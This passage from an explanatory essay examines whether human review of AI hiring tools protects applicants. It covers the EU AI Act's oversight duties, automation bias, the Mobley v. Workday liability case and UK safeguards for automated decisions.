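### Competent overseers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk". It exempts tools that do not materially influence decisions, unless they profile people, as applicant-scoring tools generally do. An employer therefore usually cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having a person review the tool's recommendations.

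The Act instead regulates the conditions in which the recruiter works. Under Article 14, the company that supplies the tool must enable the people overseeing it to disregard or override its output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

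These duties do not yet apply to recruitment tools. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Tools on the market by then have a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly.

Once the duties apply, the ten-second recruiter's employer could easily satisfy part of Article 26, because she has the authority to overrule the tool and the employer could send her on a training course. The employer would find it harder to show that she has the necessary support while she reviews 360 people an hour. The Act sets no minimum time per applicant and no limit on how often she may agree with the tool.

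Knowing about automation bias may not protect a recruiter from it. In the experiment with planted errors described earlier, a warning made people check more but did not clearly improve their choices. An employer could therefore meet the training requirement and still have recruiters who accept wrong recommendations.

### Who is liable when employers delegate screening

Under US discrimination law, an employer is responsible for its hiring practices whether or not a recruiter reviews each recommendation. A current case concerns whether the company that makes the software can be liable too.

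Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

US discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it the traditional work of rejecting or advancing candidates. By contrast, the court said, a spreadsheet's maker is not responsible if an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort people by birthdate and remove everyone over 40, because the software takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

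The court also wanted to prevent a gap in liability. It asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer that didn't know about the screening could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were exempt, no one would be liable.

In May 2025 the court allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026 the court also allowed claims under California law to proceed, and held that Workday's liability under that law depends on its own conduct, not on whether its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). None of these rulings decides whether the tools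 discriminated.

In January 2025, however, the US employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April the president ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Chang argues that the case against Workday can survive these changes because it rests on the wording of the statutes and long-established principles of agency law, not on the withdrawn guidance.

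A recruiter who spends ten seconds on each candidate would complicate a case like Mobley's. His rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no person made the decision, but here the vendor could say that the recruiter made all 1,000 decisions. Her involvement would not necessarily protect the vendor, because the court's description of an agent's work includes recommending candidates. Her power to overrule the tool could even count against the vendor, since an agent must be subject to the control of whoever it acts for, and Chang lists the ability to override individual results among the ways employers keep that control.

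### Does formal review protect applicants?

Critics argue that requiring human review can leave people worse off. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green studied government, but the hiring experiments raise similar doubts, since reviewers often reproduced a tool's bias.

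Human review can also remove an applicant's legal protection. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, notes that Britain's specific safeguards do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it. Huq is writing about public authorities, but the same provisions apply to employers. Under these provisions, an applicant can demand that a person look at the case if software alone rejected it, but not if a recruiter genuinely considered the application and followed the same bad advice.

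The ten-second review can be even worse for the applicant. It may be too superficial to count legally as human review, but the employer believes it is enough and so offers no safeguards. The ICO found employers that lacked the required safeguards for this reason, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision.

Defenders of human review can reply that it makes someone responsible. An employer that names a reviewer and records what the reviewer did cannot easily blame the software. A log showing 1,000 decisions at ten seconds each would also be useful evidence against the employer for a regulator or court. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. Rijo explains that they cannot refuse simply by claiming a trade secret, but must submit that claim to the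 authority or court.

This reply is persuasive about responsibility, but it depends on applicants knowing that they have something to challenge. Most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too general to properly explain how employers used automated decisions or candidates' data. An applicant who receives a standard rejection email cannot tell how long a recruiter spent on the application.

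An applicant's right to challenge an automated decision may also correct more mistakes than routine review does. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the employer is deciding, from human intervention, which an applicant can request after an automated decision. A recruiter reviewing 1,000 recommendations has little indication of which are wrong, but if a rejected nurse writes to say that the software missed her registration, the recruiter knows what to check.
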